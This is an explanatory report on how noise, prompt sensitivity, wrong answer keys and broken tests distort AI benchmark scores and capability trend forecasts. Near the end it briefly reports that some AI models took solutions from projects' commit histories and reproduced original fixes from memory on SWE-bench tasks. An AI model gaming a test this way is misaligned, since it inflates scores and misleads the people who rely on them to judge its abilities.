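# Noise in AI benchmark scores and how to model it when fitting capability trends

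## What a benchmark score estimates and how it can be wrong

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks ("items") with a rule for marking the answers. Testers give the items to an AI model, mark each response and publish the share it got right. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from GitHub projects. Developers use the scores to show that a new AI model beats the last one. Forecasters plot the scores against the models' release dates to estimate how fast AI is improving.

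A benchmark score is an estimate. The same AI model would have scored somewhat differently on other questions, with another prompt, on a second attempt or against a corrected answer key. Most published comparisons leave out this uncertainty. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per AI model and declaring the model with the higher figure better. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

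Suppose an AI model gets 350 of 500 benchmark items right (70%). A few months later its successor gets 365 right (73%), and the developer announces progress. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell whether the developer is right.

### From item to average

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides an evaluation into selecting the items, scoring the AI model on each one, and aggregating the item scores into a single number. Scoring involves the most choices. The tester puts each item in a prompt template, which tells the model how to answer, and sends it to whichever company hosts the model. The model writes its answer piece by piece, and the software picks each piece according to probabilities the model has computed. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks an unlikely piece. At zero it always picks the most likely piece, and at higher settings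 the same prompt can lead to different answers.

Even a simple benchmark can be run in different ways. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond. All four use the same questions and answer options, but the wording of the instructions varies, and the default temperature is 0, 0.5 or 1. Tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug, also need a scaffold (software that gives the AI model tools and manages its steps) and a working computer environment. The environment can fail, as when infrastructure trouble meant OpenAI could test its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems.

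The next step is to mark each response. For multiple choice, a program searches the response for a letter. For code, a test suite runs what the AI model wrote. Some benchmarks use a second AI model as the grader, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of grader can have a sizable effect on the score. In the imaginary case, each item is scored 1 or 0, and 70% is the average of the 500 scores.

### Which quantity the score is meant to estimate

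A benchmark score can estimate at least two different quantities, which statisticians call estimands. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives each its own statistical treatment. NIST's summary, *New Report*, calls them benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on exactly the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the wider universe of similar items. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes the element of chance in which items the benchmark's makers picked. Two AI models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

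Most people who quote a score care about the wider universe of tasks, such as fixing new bugs, rather than the 500 already fixed bugs in a benchmark. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) connects the two by assuming that the items were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. This assumption is useful but usually false. Bean and colleagues found random sampling in only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, which can be biased. Their example is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score would not predict performance on problems with large numbers, even if the tester added more AIME problems. An error bar based on Miller's assumption applies only to items like those in the benchmark.

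*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows how much the choice of population matters by reanalyzing results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The data were 15 AI models' answers to 100 questions per subject, each asked with 100 versions of the prompt. Neuhof and Benjamini first treated every answer as a separate observation and got a firm ranking, but it holds only for this exact set of questions and prompts. Next they treated the 57 subjects as a sample from all the subjects a test-maker might have included. The intervals then overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. When they treated the prompts as the sample instead, the ranking became firm again. The average gap between any two models was the same in all three analyses, but its error bar changed with the population.

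The configuration (prompt, scaffold, sampling settings, provider and scoring method) raises the same issue. Huang (2026) points out in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* that a leaderboard row describes an AI model inside one configuration. To support a claim about the AI model alone, testers would have to try several scaffolds with each AI model and several AI models with each scaffold.

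### Four sources of error

A benchmark includes only some of the items it could have included, which causes sampling error. A different set of 500 items might have contained a few more that the successor model answers correctly, giving it a higher score.

Run-to-run variance is the spread of scores when the same AI model repeats the same items in the same configuration. Variance is the average squared distance of results from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Statisticians work with variances because, unlike standard deviations, they add up across independent sources. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark of only 37 questions, reports a standard deviation of 0.08 across five repeat runs of each main AI model. The total uncertainty of a single-run score, including the error from having so few questions, was 0.17. The small number of questions must therefore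 account for about 0.15, since 0.08² + 0.15² = 0.17². Removing the run-to-run part entirely would only reduce the total from 0.17 to 0.15.

An average score can hide the mix of these two kinds of variation. NIST describes two task sets from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of AI models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other of arguments to be judged logically valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on any given question but did much better on some questions than others. On the logic problems, performance varied less between questions, but the answers to each question were less consistent. Running each question more times would therefore help more with the logic problems, while adding questions would help more with the table problems.

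Configuration is the third source of error. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an AI model from OpenAI, on GPQA-Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeating a single set-up produced a similar spread. Changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified had a larger effect, shifting GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

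Finally, a score can be wrong because of label error, which includes wrong answer keys, ambiguous items, and tests that reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that some of the items on which AI models disagreed most had published labels that were hard to defend or refute. In such cases, part of the error attributed to the AI model is the annotator's. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues that when several answers are legitimate and the marker accepts only one, the scoring adds uncertainty that nobody can eliminate.

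Which of these sources counts as error depends on the claim. For the imaginary pair of AI models there are four possible claims:

| The successor is better on … | What could have come out differently |
|---|---|
| these 500 items, in this configuration | the run |
| all similar items, in this configuration | the run and the choice of items |
| these 500 items, in any reasonable configuration | the run and the configuration |
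| all similar items, in any reasonable configuration | the run, the items and the configuration |

Label errors can distort every row, since none of the four claims is about agreement with a faulty key.

### Random error and fixed offsets

The international vocabulary of measurement, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements. The rest is systematic error, which this report calls a fixed offset.

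Averaging reduces random error but not a fixed offset. Random error is usually measured by the standard error, which is the standard deviation an estimate would show if the whole measurement were repeated many times. With independent observations, the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so using four times as many items halves it. GPQA-Diamond illustrates a fixed offset. Every question has four options, so blind guessing gives 25% on average. Epoch AI ran the older AI model Yi-34B-Chat on it 16 times and got a mean of 15%, because the marking program gave no points for answers in the wrong format. More runs would have made the 15% estimate more precise without correcting this offset.

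Scores from different testers also differ by offsets of this kind. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because people who report scores often leave out the prompt and temperature.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, put the distinction into an equation. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, writes an observed score as a true score plus random error with a mean of zero, $\phi = \theta + \epsilon$. For an AI model's result on item $i$ they propose

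$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

where $s(x_i)$ is the shift due to the item's phrasing, $r(h)$ the shift due to settings such as temperature, and $g(c)$ the shift due to context such as the system prompt. Only $\epsilon_i$ is sure to average out. One might hope that the phrasing shifts average out too, over hundreds of items. Jo and Wilson doubt it, because each item usually gets a single phrasing and the same few people write all of them, so the shifts may lean the same way.

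Whether a shift acts as an offset or as random error depends partly on the tester's choices. The effect of a prompt is an offset if the tester uses that prompt for the whole run, but averaging can reduce it if the tester uses twenty different prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats items and prompt wordings as random draws, but treats temperature and the choice of AI model as fixed because testers pick those on purpose. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. In the paper's simulations, an interval that reflects only the number of items does so less and less often as the benchmark grows, because it narrows around a value that the offset has shifted.

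### Why three points are not always three points

*A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that is sensitive only within a certain range. If all the tasks are too hard or too easy for two AI models, their scores will be nearly equal even when their abilities differ. Statistical models of scores therefore often use the logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, the logarithm of the odds of success, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 70% to 73% removes a tenth of an AI model's errors and adds about 0.15 on the logit scale, while going from 96% to 99% removes three quarters of its errors and adds about 1.42. The stretching also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the benchmark. An AI model that scores 99% on 500 items fails only five, and five wrong answer keys could explain all of those failures.

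### What one would need to know about 70% and 73%

The gap in the imaginary case is 15 items. Before calling it progress, a careful reader would want answers to at least these questions:

- On which items did the two AI models differ? The successor may have gained 15 items and lost none, or gained 80 and lost 65. The percentages are the same, but the second pattern looks far more like chance.
- How much does each score move on a rerun, and does the developer's figure come from one run, an average, or the best of several?
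- Did both AI models have the same prompt, scaffold, sampling settings and provider? Using the same configuration for both removes an offset from the comparison only if it affects both equally, and the 11 and 15 points for scaffolds suggest that it often won't.
- How many of the 500 items have faulty keys or tests, and do the faults hurt one AI model more than the other?
- Had the successor seen the items in training? Inference from a score to new data requires evaluation data that is independent of the AI model, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains.
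- How many other comparisons did someone look at before choosing this one, and how large would a gap have to be to matter in practice?

Real leaderboards have the same problem, with even smaller gaps. Huang discusses two leading SWE-bench Verified entries that scored 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two items in 500. Of the 45 possible pairs among the top ten, 39 were unresolved. He counts a pair as unresolved if the interval for the difference includes zero or the gap is under 2 points, so some of the 39 may be real differences too small to matter. Chandrahas got clearer results for nine AI models on the much larger MMLU. Five of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were significant after he corrected for all 36 pairwise comparisons.

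### From two scores to a trend

When a forecaster fits a line through many scores, random errors scatter the points around it. An offset that is constant on the scale being fitted moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Offsets that drift over time are more dangerous because they can change the slope. If testers use better scaffolds every year, for example, the line will combine improvement in the AI models with improvement in the scaffolds, and the forecaster can't separate the two from the scores alone.

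Combining benchmarks adds both data and configurations. Epoch AI fits its capabilities index to scores from 59 benchmarks, taken partly from its own runs and partly from outside leaderboards, and reports values for 264 AI models. A hierarchical model can estimate several sources of error along with the trend, but it needs repeated measurements or records of the settings to separate those sources.

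Published benchmark results rarely include all the settings needed to repeat them, and few have been reported by more than one party. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results. At least one basic setting needed for a repeat was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of AI model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature was missing for 93.9%. For 98.2% of the pairs of AI model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold makes no allowance for sampling error, so some of the disagreement is probably chance, but a forecaster has no good way to tell how much without the missing settings.

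## Prompt wording and format, 2021 to 2026

In the early 2020s, testers usually wrote one prompt template for a benchmark, ran it once and published the score. *POSIX* (2024) points out that standard benchmarks such as MMLU mainly measured accuracy, and that the documents developers publish with a new AI model often did not mention prompt sensitivity, the change in score when a prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning does not. Researchers had been finding reasons to worry about prompt sensitivity since 2021.

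*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) showed early on that the order of examples can affect scores in few-shot prompting, where the tester puts a handful of solved examples before the real question. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues kept the same examples and changed only their order. On text-classification tasks, some orders gave nearly state-of-the-art accuracy and others gave little better than random guessing. Larger AI models were also affected, and an order that suited one model did not carry over to another, so testers couldn't find one best order and use it for every model.

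Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the separators, spacing and capital letters in prompts. The largest gap between two formats was 76 percentage points, for Llama-2-13B, but the median gap was about 7.5 points. The best-to-worst gap grows with the number of formats tested. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of ten formats lie about three standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of a hundred about five. A statistical model of noise needs the standard deviation, which is much smaller than the best-to-worst gap.

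Two studies from 2024 showed that prompt wording and format can change AI models' rankings as well as their scores. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and collected results from 20 AI models on 6.5 million instances. Different paraphrases changed both the scores and the rankings. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani and colleagues found that shuffling the answer options on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, or changing the answer selection method, moved AI models by up to eight places on the leaderboard.

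### How a harmless change moves a score

Part of the explanation is answer-option bias. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that AI models tend to favour particular option letters regardless of the content. An AI model that knows 60% of the answers and picks A whenever it doesn't know would score 70% if the correct answers were spread evenly over four letters. With the same knowledge, it would score 100% if a tester moved every correct answer to A, and 60% if the tester moved them all to D.

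Scores also depend on the scoring method. Many early evaluations used log-likelihood scoring, in which the software attaches each candidate answer to the prompt and counts the one the AI model finds most probable as its choice, so the model never writes an answer. This takes little compute and works even for AI models that haven't been trained to follow instructions. But the probability of a phrase depends on how natural it sounds as well as whether it is true. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tests a correction, ParaEval, which gives every option several paraphrases and keeps the most probable one. On four open-weight AI models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, paraphrasing only the correct answer inflated scores by 5 to 9 points. An option's wording can therefore change a score by more than the gap between most neighbours on a leaderboard.

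The alternative is to let the AI model write freely and have a program find the answer in the text. Rigid programs introduce other errors, like the one that gave Yi-34B-Chat a score below blind guessing. On NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, the standard program counts overlapping words. If the answer key has "50 years" and the AI model writes "Fifty years", it gets half marks. A prompt that happens to elicit digits will then score higher than one that elicits words.

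### Measuring the spread instead of picking a prompt

If a score depends on the template, a tester can report the distribution of scores over many templates, but each added template requires running the whole benchmark again. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so 100 templates would require 1.4 million answers from each AI model.

Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Multi-Prompt Evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval that needs only a small fraction of those answers. The tester runs a scattered selection of template-item pairs and fits an equation to the results. In its simplest form the equation is

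$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the AI model answers item $j$ correctly under template $i$, $\theta_i$ measures how much the template helps, and $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item. The fitted equation predicts the missing answers. Averaging the observed and predicted answers for each template gives 100 estimated scores, from which the tester can read the median, the worst 5% and so on. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues got accurate estimates for 100 templates at the cost of two ordinary runs, or 2% of the full grid.

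The simple equation assumes that a template makes all items easier or all items harder, so it has no term for a template that helps on some items and hurts on others. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliableEval* that PromptEval fits generated text poorly because it assumes answers are either right or wrong.

Their own method works out how many prompt variants a tester needs. They treat all prompts with the same meaning as a population $S$ and call a random sample $S'$ of $n$ prompts reliable if

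$$P\big[\,|\mu(S')-\mu(S)|>\epsilon\,\big]<\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score (they set the same condition for the variance). They suggest $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$, meaning that the sample mean should be within one point of the true mean at least 90% of the time. Nobody can list every possible prompt, so the tester runs a cheap reference AI model on 100 variants and treats the result as the truth. The tester then draws many smaller samples from the 100 and looks for the smallest $n$ at which the 95th percentile of the deviations falls below one point.

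A rough formula shows what drives the answer. If scores have standard deviation $s$ across prompts, the mean of $n$ independent prompts meets the one-point target when $n$ is at least about $(1.96\,s/0.01)^2$. A standard deviation of half a point calls for one prompt, 2 points for 16, and 5 points for nearly 100. (The condition on the variance adds little, because even a standard deviation of 10 points is a variance of only 0.01.)

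Lior and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The number of prompts needed varied with both the benchmark and the AI model. The number needed for the small Llama-3.1-8B was a safe upper bound for its 70-billion-parameter relative, so testers may be able to use a cheaper model to estimate how many prompts they need. The score distributions of the five AI models often overlapped, and Lior and colleagues conclude that someone could cherry-pick a prompt to support a particular ranking.

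Some of that spread has other causes. GPT-4o ran at temperature 1.0, so its scores include run-to-run variance. On SimpleQA, each resampling drew a new set of 1,000 questions, which adds sampling error of roughly 1.5 points. Overlapping distributions also don't prove that a ranking is unstable, because two AI models' scores can rise and fall together when the models get the same prompts.

Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) built a test framework, *SCORE*, that repeats a benchmark in several set-ups and reports both accuracy and consistency, the share of pairs of answers to the same question that agree. Paraphrasing the prompt changed accuracy by up to 10% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and reordering the answer choices changed it by up to 6.1% on AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams.

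### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording measured in earlier studies came from faulty marking. They tested seven AI models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1-mini, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They marked the answers once with the older methods (log-likelihood scoring for multiple choice, fixed extraction rules for most of the rest) and once with another AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each response matched the reference answer.

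The difference was very large for some AI models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's scores ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the AI judge. By the rough formula above, an evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts with log-likelihood scoring and one with the AI judge.

One of the 12 templates, which tells the AI model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", suggests a reason. An AI model that obeys will start with "I", but log-likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of the options themselves, which the model has no reason to put first. Those probabilities are therefore likely to be less meaningful for models that follow the instruction better.

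Rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues compared them using the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template puts the AI models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated:

| Benchmark | AI models | Older scoring | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open-weight | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open-weight | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 open-weight | 0.15 | 0.50 |
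| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH row best supports the claim that crude marking caused the trouble. The extraction rules for MATH use algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and they did as well as the AI judge. Testers therefore don't always need a second AI model to fix the problem.

The GPQA-Diamond results support the argument less well. The correlation among the four open-weight AI models is 0.50, so their rankings still change considerably. It rises to 0.90 when the three commercial AI models are included, but rankings are easier to reproduce when the AI models differ widely in ability. Human annotators also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 was right every time or wrong every time on only 52% of the questions.

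The average score can stay stable while individual answers change, if the changes cancel out. If the other 48% of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions were independent coin tosses, the score would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across templates. Hua and colleagues have good evidence that the average moves little when answers are marked well, but weaker evidence that the prompt has little effect on the answers themselves.

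Their templates also list the answer options in the same order every time, so the experiment can't detect a preference for the first option. Lior and colleagues shuffled the order, which may be one reason the two studies reached such different conclusions about AI models of roughly the same generation.

AI judges also add some error. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o-mini hardly changed the spread of scores for six of the seven AI models on ARC-Challenge, but Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it marked its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini marked them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that judges are also sensitive to the wording of their own prompts, such as "You are an expert evaluator" or "Act as a judge". Testers who use an AI judge should therefore keep the judge and its prompt fixed, or vary them deliberately and report the effect.

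### Newer AI models

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem is not fading as AI models improve, even in reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering. Some of this evidence is hard to interpret.

*Brittlebench* (2026) altered prompts without changing their meaning and found average performance losses of up to about 21%. Frontier models were sensitive in much the same way as smaller open-weight ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared the accuracy of 11 models on original and paraphrased questions. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7% and GPT-OSS 20B from 94.0% to 89.1%. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen-3 0.6B's accuracy on the original questions from 62.7% to 84.0%, but its loss from paraphrasing grew slightly, from 4.4 to 5.6 points.

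Every AI model in that comparison lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points. If paraphrasing only added noise, some scores should have gone up. The AI models may have seen the original wording in training, or some paraphrases may have made the questions ambiguous or changed the correct answer. In the second case, the new questions would contain label errors, and the drop would be weak evidence about the AI models themselves. Those errors would appear to affect strong AI models most on the logit scale, where GPT-4.1's loss is about three times that of Qwen-3 0.6B without reasoning.

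*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested AI models that rate how well a robot carried out an instruction, rewording the instruction while keeping the robot's actions the same. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's ratings more robust to rewording but Claude Sonnet 4.6's less robust, and larger models within a family tended to be more sensitive. This is a specialised task, so the pattern may not hold for exam questions.

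*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent large test of consistency, a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, 16 correct answers in total. The best five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the stricter family measure, those five averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

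A fall of this kind is partly expected, because passing a family takes 16 correct answers. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed only $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%, of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must cluster in a minority of families. The drop from about 97% to 86% matters to anyone who needs a correct answer every time, but it is smaller than independent errors would produce.

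The strict score is also a poor measure of prompt sensitivity because it mixes variation between repeated attempts with variation between variants. The variants may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, so some are effectively new items. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five earlier AI models had failed at least once in four attempts, so the failure rates don't describe everyday questions. With 136 families, Astra's 92.4% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the published intervals come from resampling whole families, which accounts for the similarity of questions within a family.

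### What this means for old and new scores

Testers now document more of their choices. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the public methodology of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, includes prompt templates, the rule for extracting multiple-choice answers and the prompt for an AI model that checks whether two answers are equal. It lists GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy evaluations. Agent tasks have taken over much of their role, and in these tasks the wording of the prompt is one part of a larger scaffold.

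Forecasters still use the older scores, however, and crude marking could make them too low as well as noisy. Hua and colleagues retested Llama-2-7B-Chat, an AI model from 2023. Its average over the templates was 37% with the older scoring and 56% with the AI judge, and the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2. If a forecaster plots the 37% next to a newer model's judge-marked score, 19 points of the apparent progress come from the change in marking.

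## Wrong answer keys and faulty tests, 2021 to 2026

Better marking helps only if the answer key is right. Machine-learning researchers had long known that training data contain wrong labels, but they usually trusted the labels in test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller checked ten popular test sets of images, text and audio for wrong labels in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021).

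Checking all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet test data by hand would have cost too much, so Northcutt and colleagues had a classifier estimate the probability of every label for each item. They flagged items where another label was clearly more probable than the official one. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a sample of them for the two largest sets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with the official label. The workers confirmed about half of the flags. The error rate was 5.8% for ImageNet and averaged at least 3.3% across the test sets, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for the doodles of QuickDraw.

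This method misses any wrong label that the classifier also predicts. Experts reviewed a random sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs and found problems with 16% of those labels too, which puts the total nearer 20%. More than half of these extra cases were photographs that fitted two labels, so the rate depends heavily on what counts as an error.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. Fourteen experts re-annotated 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects by hand and looked up the original source where they could. In Virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, mostly because of wrong answer keys. Other faulty questions refer to a missing equation or have no correct option, perhaps because someone cut five options down to four.

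Gema and colleagues also found that model rankings changed a lot when they dropped the faulty questions. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, rose from 16th to joint first in Virology. But some of the changes must have another cause. GPT-4's score in Human Sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, and dropping questions could cause that only if at least 84% of them were faulty. The prompting or marking probably changed as well.

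In the next large audit, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading AI models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys, removed badly written questions and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 27 of 300 questions were faulty. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent errors came from faulty questions or answer keys.

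### How label errors distort a score

Suppose that a share $w$ of the keys is wrong, and that an AI model matches a wrong key with probability $g$. If its true score is $p$, and the wrong keys are no more common on hard items than on easy ones, the observed score is

$$q=(1-w)\,p+w\,g$$

Even a perfect AI model then scores only $1-w(1-g)$. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language AI model, puts this ceiling at about 96% for ArabicMMLU.

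If $w=0.05$ and $g=0$, true scores of 90% and 98% appear as 85.5% and 93.1%. The measured gap is only slightly smaller than the true gap in percentage points (7.6 instead of 8), but about half as large on the logit scale (0.83 instead of 1.69).

The loss grows toward the ceiling. For $g=0$, a small true gain on the logit scale shows up multiplied by $(1-p)/(1-q)$:

| True score | Observed score | Share of a small logit gain that remains visible |
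|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 29% |

An AI model series that improves at a steady rate in logits will therefore seem to slow down as it nears the ceiling. A forecaster needs to know $w$ and $g$ before concluding that progress has slowed.

Running the benchmark more times doesn't correct for wrong keys, because the same keys are wrong in every run and the average score converges to $q$ instead of $p$. Adding items from the same source doesn't help either, because about 5% of the new keys will be wrong too.

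Solving the equation for $p$ can correct the score for wrong keys, but near the ceiling the result is very sensitive to $w$. With $g=0$, an observed 93.1% implies a true score of 96.0% if 3% of the keys are wrong, 98% if 5% are, and 100% if 6.9% are. Audits don't usually measure the error rate that precisely.

The value of $g$ matters just as much, and it is often well above zero. The AI models that Vendrow and colleagues tested averaged 10.1 errors on the original GSM8K questions and 5.2 on the cleaned set. The 27 faulty questions caused only about five errors per AI model, so $g$ was roughly 0.8. Many ambiguous questions have an obvious intended reading. In the example above, $g=0.8$ would raise the observed gain from 0.83 to 1.37 logits. In the results of Gema and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on Virology overall and 91% on its sound questions, which implies a $g$ of about 0.37.

 

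$g$ also need not stay constant. On 1,428 ImageNet photographs with a clearly wrong label, Northcutt and colleagues found that image classifiers matched the wrong label between 6.5% and 19.6% of the time, and the classifiers with the best ordinary scores tended to match it most often. They had apparently learned the labellers' habits. If $g$ rises with capability, some of the observed progress comes from reproducing the answer key's mistakes more often.

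### Very high reliability

Vendrow and colleagues found that almost every AI model they tested still made mistakes on most of the benchmarks they had cleaned of bad labels. Developers often retire a benchmark when scores reach around 95% and blame the remaining failures on bad labels, but these results show that some of those failures are real model errors.

If an AI model truly fails one question in 1,000, a benchmark of 10,000 questions with 1% wrong keys and $g=0$ will show about 110 failures, of which only 10 are real. A successor that fails a tenth as often will still show about 101. A tester can measure such failure rates from the score alone only if label errors are far rarer than real failures.

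The alternative is to inspect every failure by hand, as Vendrow and colleagues did. The number of questions then limits how precisely a low failure rate can be measured. OpenAI's o1 made no errors on the 171 questions of the cleaned MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, but a model with a failure rate as high as 1.7% would still get a perfect score 5% of the time.

### Tests that reject correct code

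Coding benchmarks use test suites instead of answer keys. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tests from the original fix to each bug, and many of those tests rejected other valid fixes. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

Many faults remained after the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one problem require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for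 features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible, and that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some original fixes or problem details from memory. If those 31 were among the 82, $g$ was about 0.38.

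The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, an observed gain of 0.35 logits. The true gain depends on how often the AI models passed the flawed problems:

| Assumed pass rate on the 82 flawed problems | Implied true gain, in logits |
|---|---|
| 0% throughout | 1.25 |
| 38% throughout | 0.60 |
| rising from 20% to 38% | 0.34 |

The same two scores could therefore reflect progress more than three times as fast as it looked, or no hidden progress. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

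OpenAI soon withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, after estimating that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents working under a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

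About 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, so a model that failed all of them could not score much above 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Copying may explain some of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some AI models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

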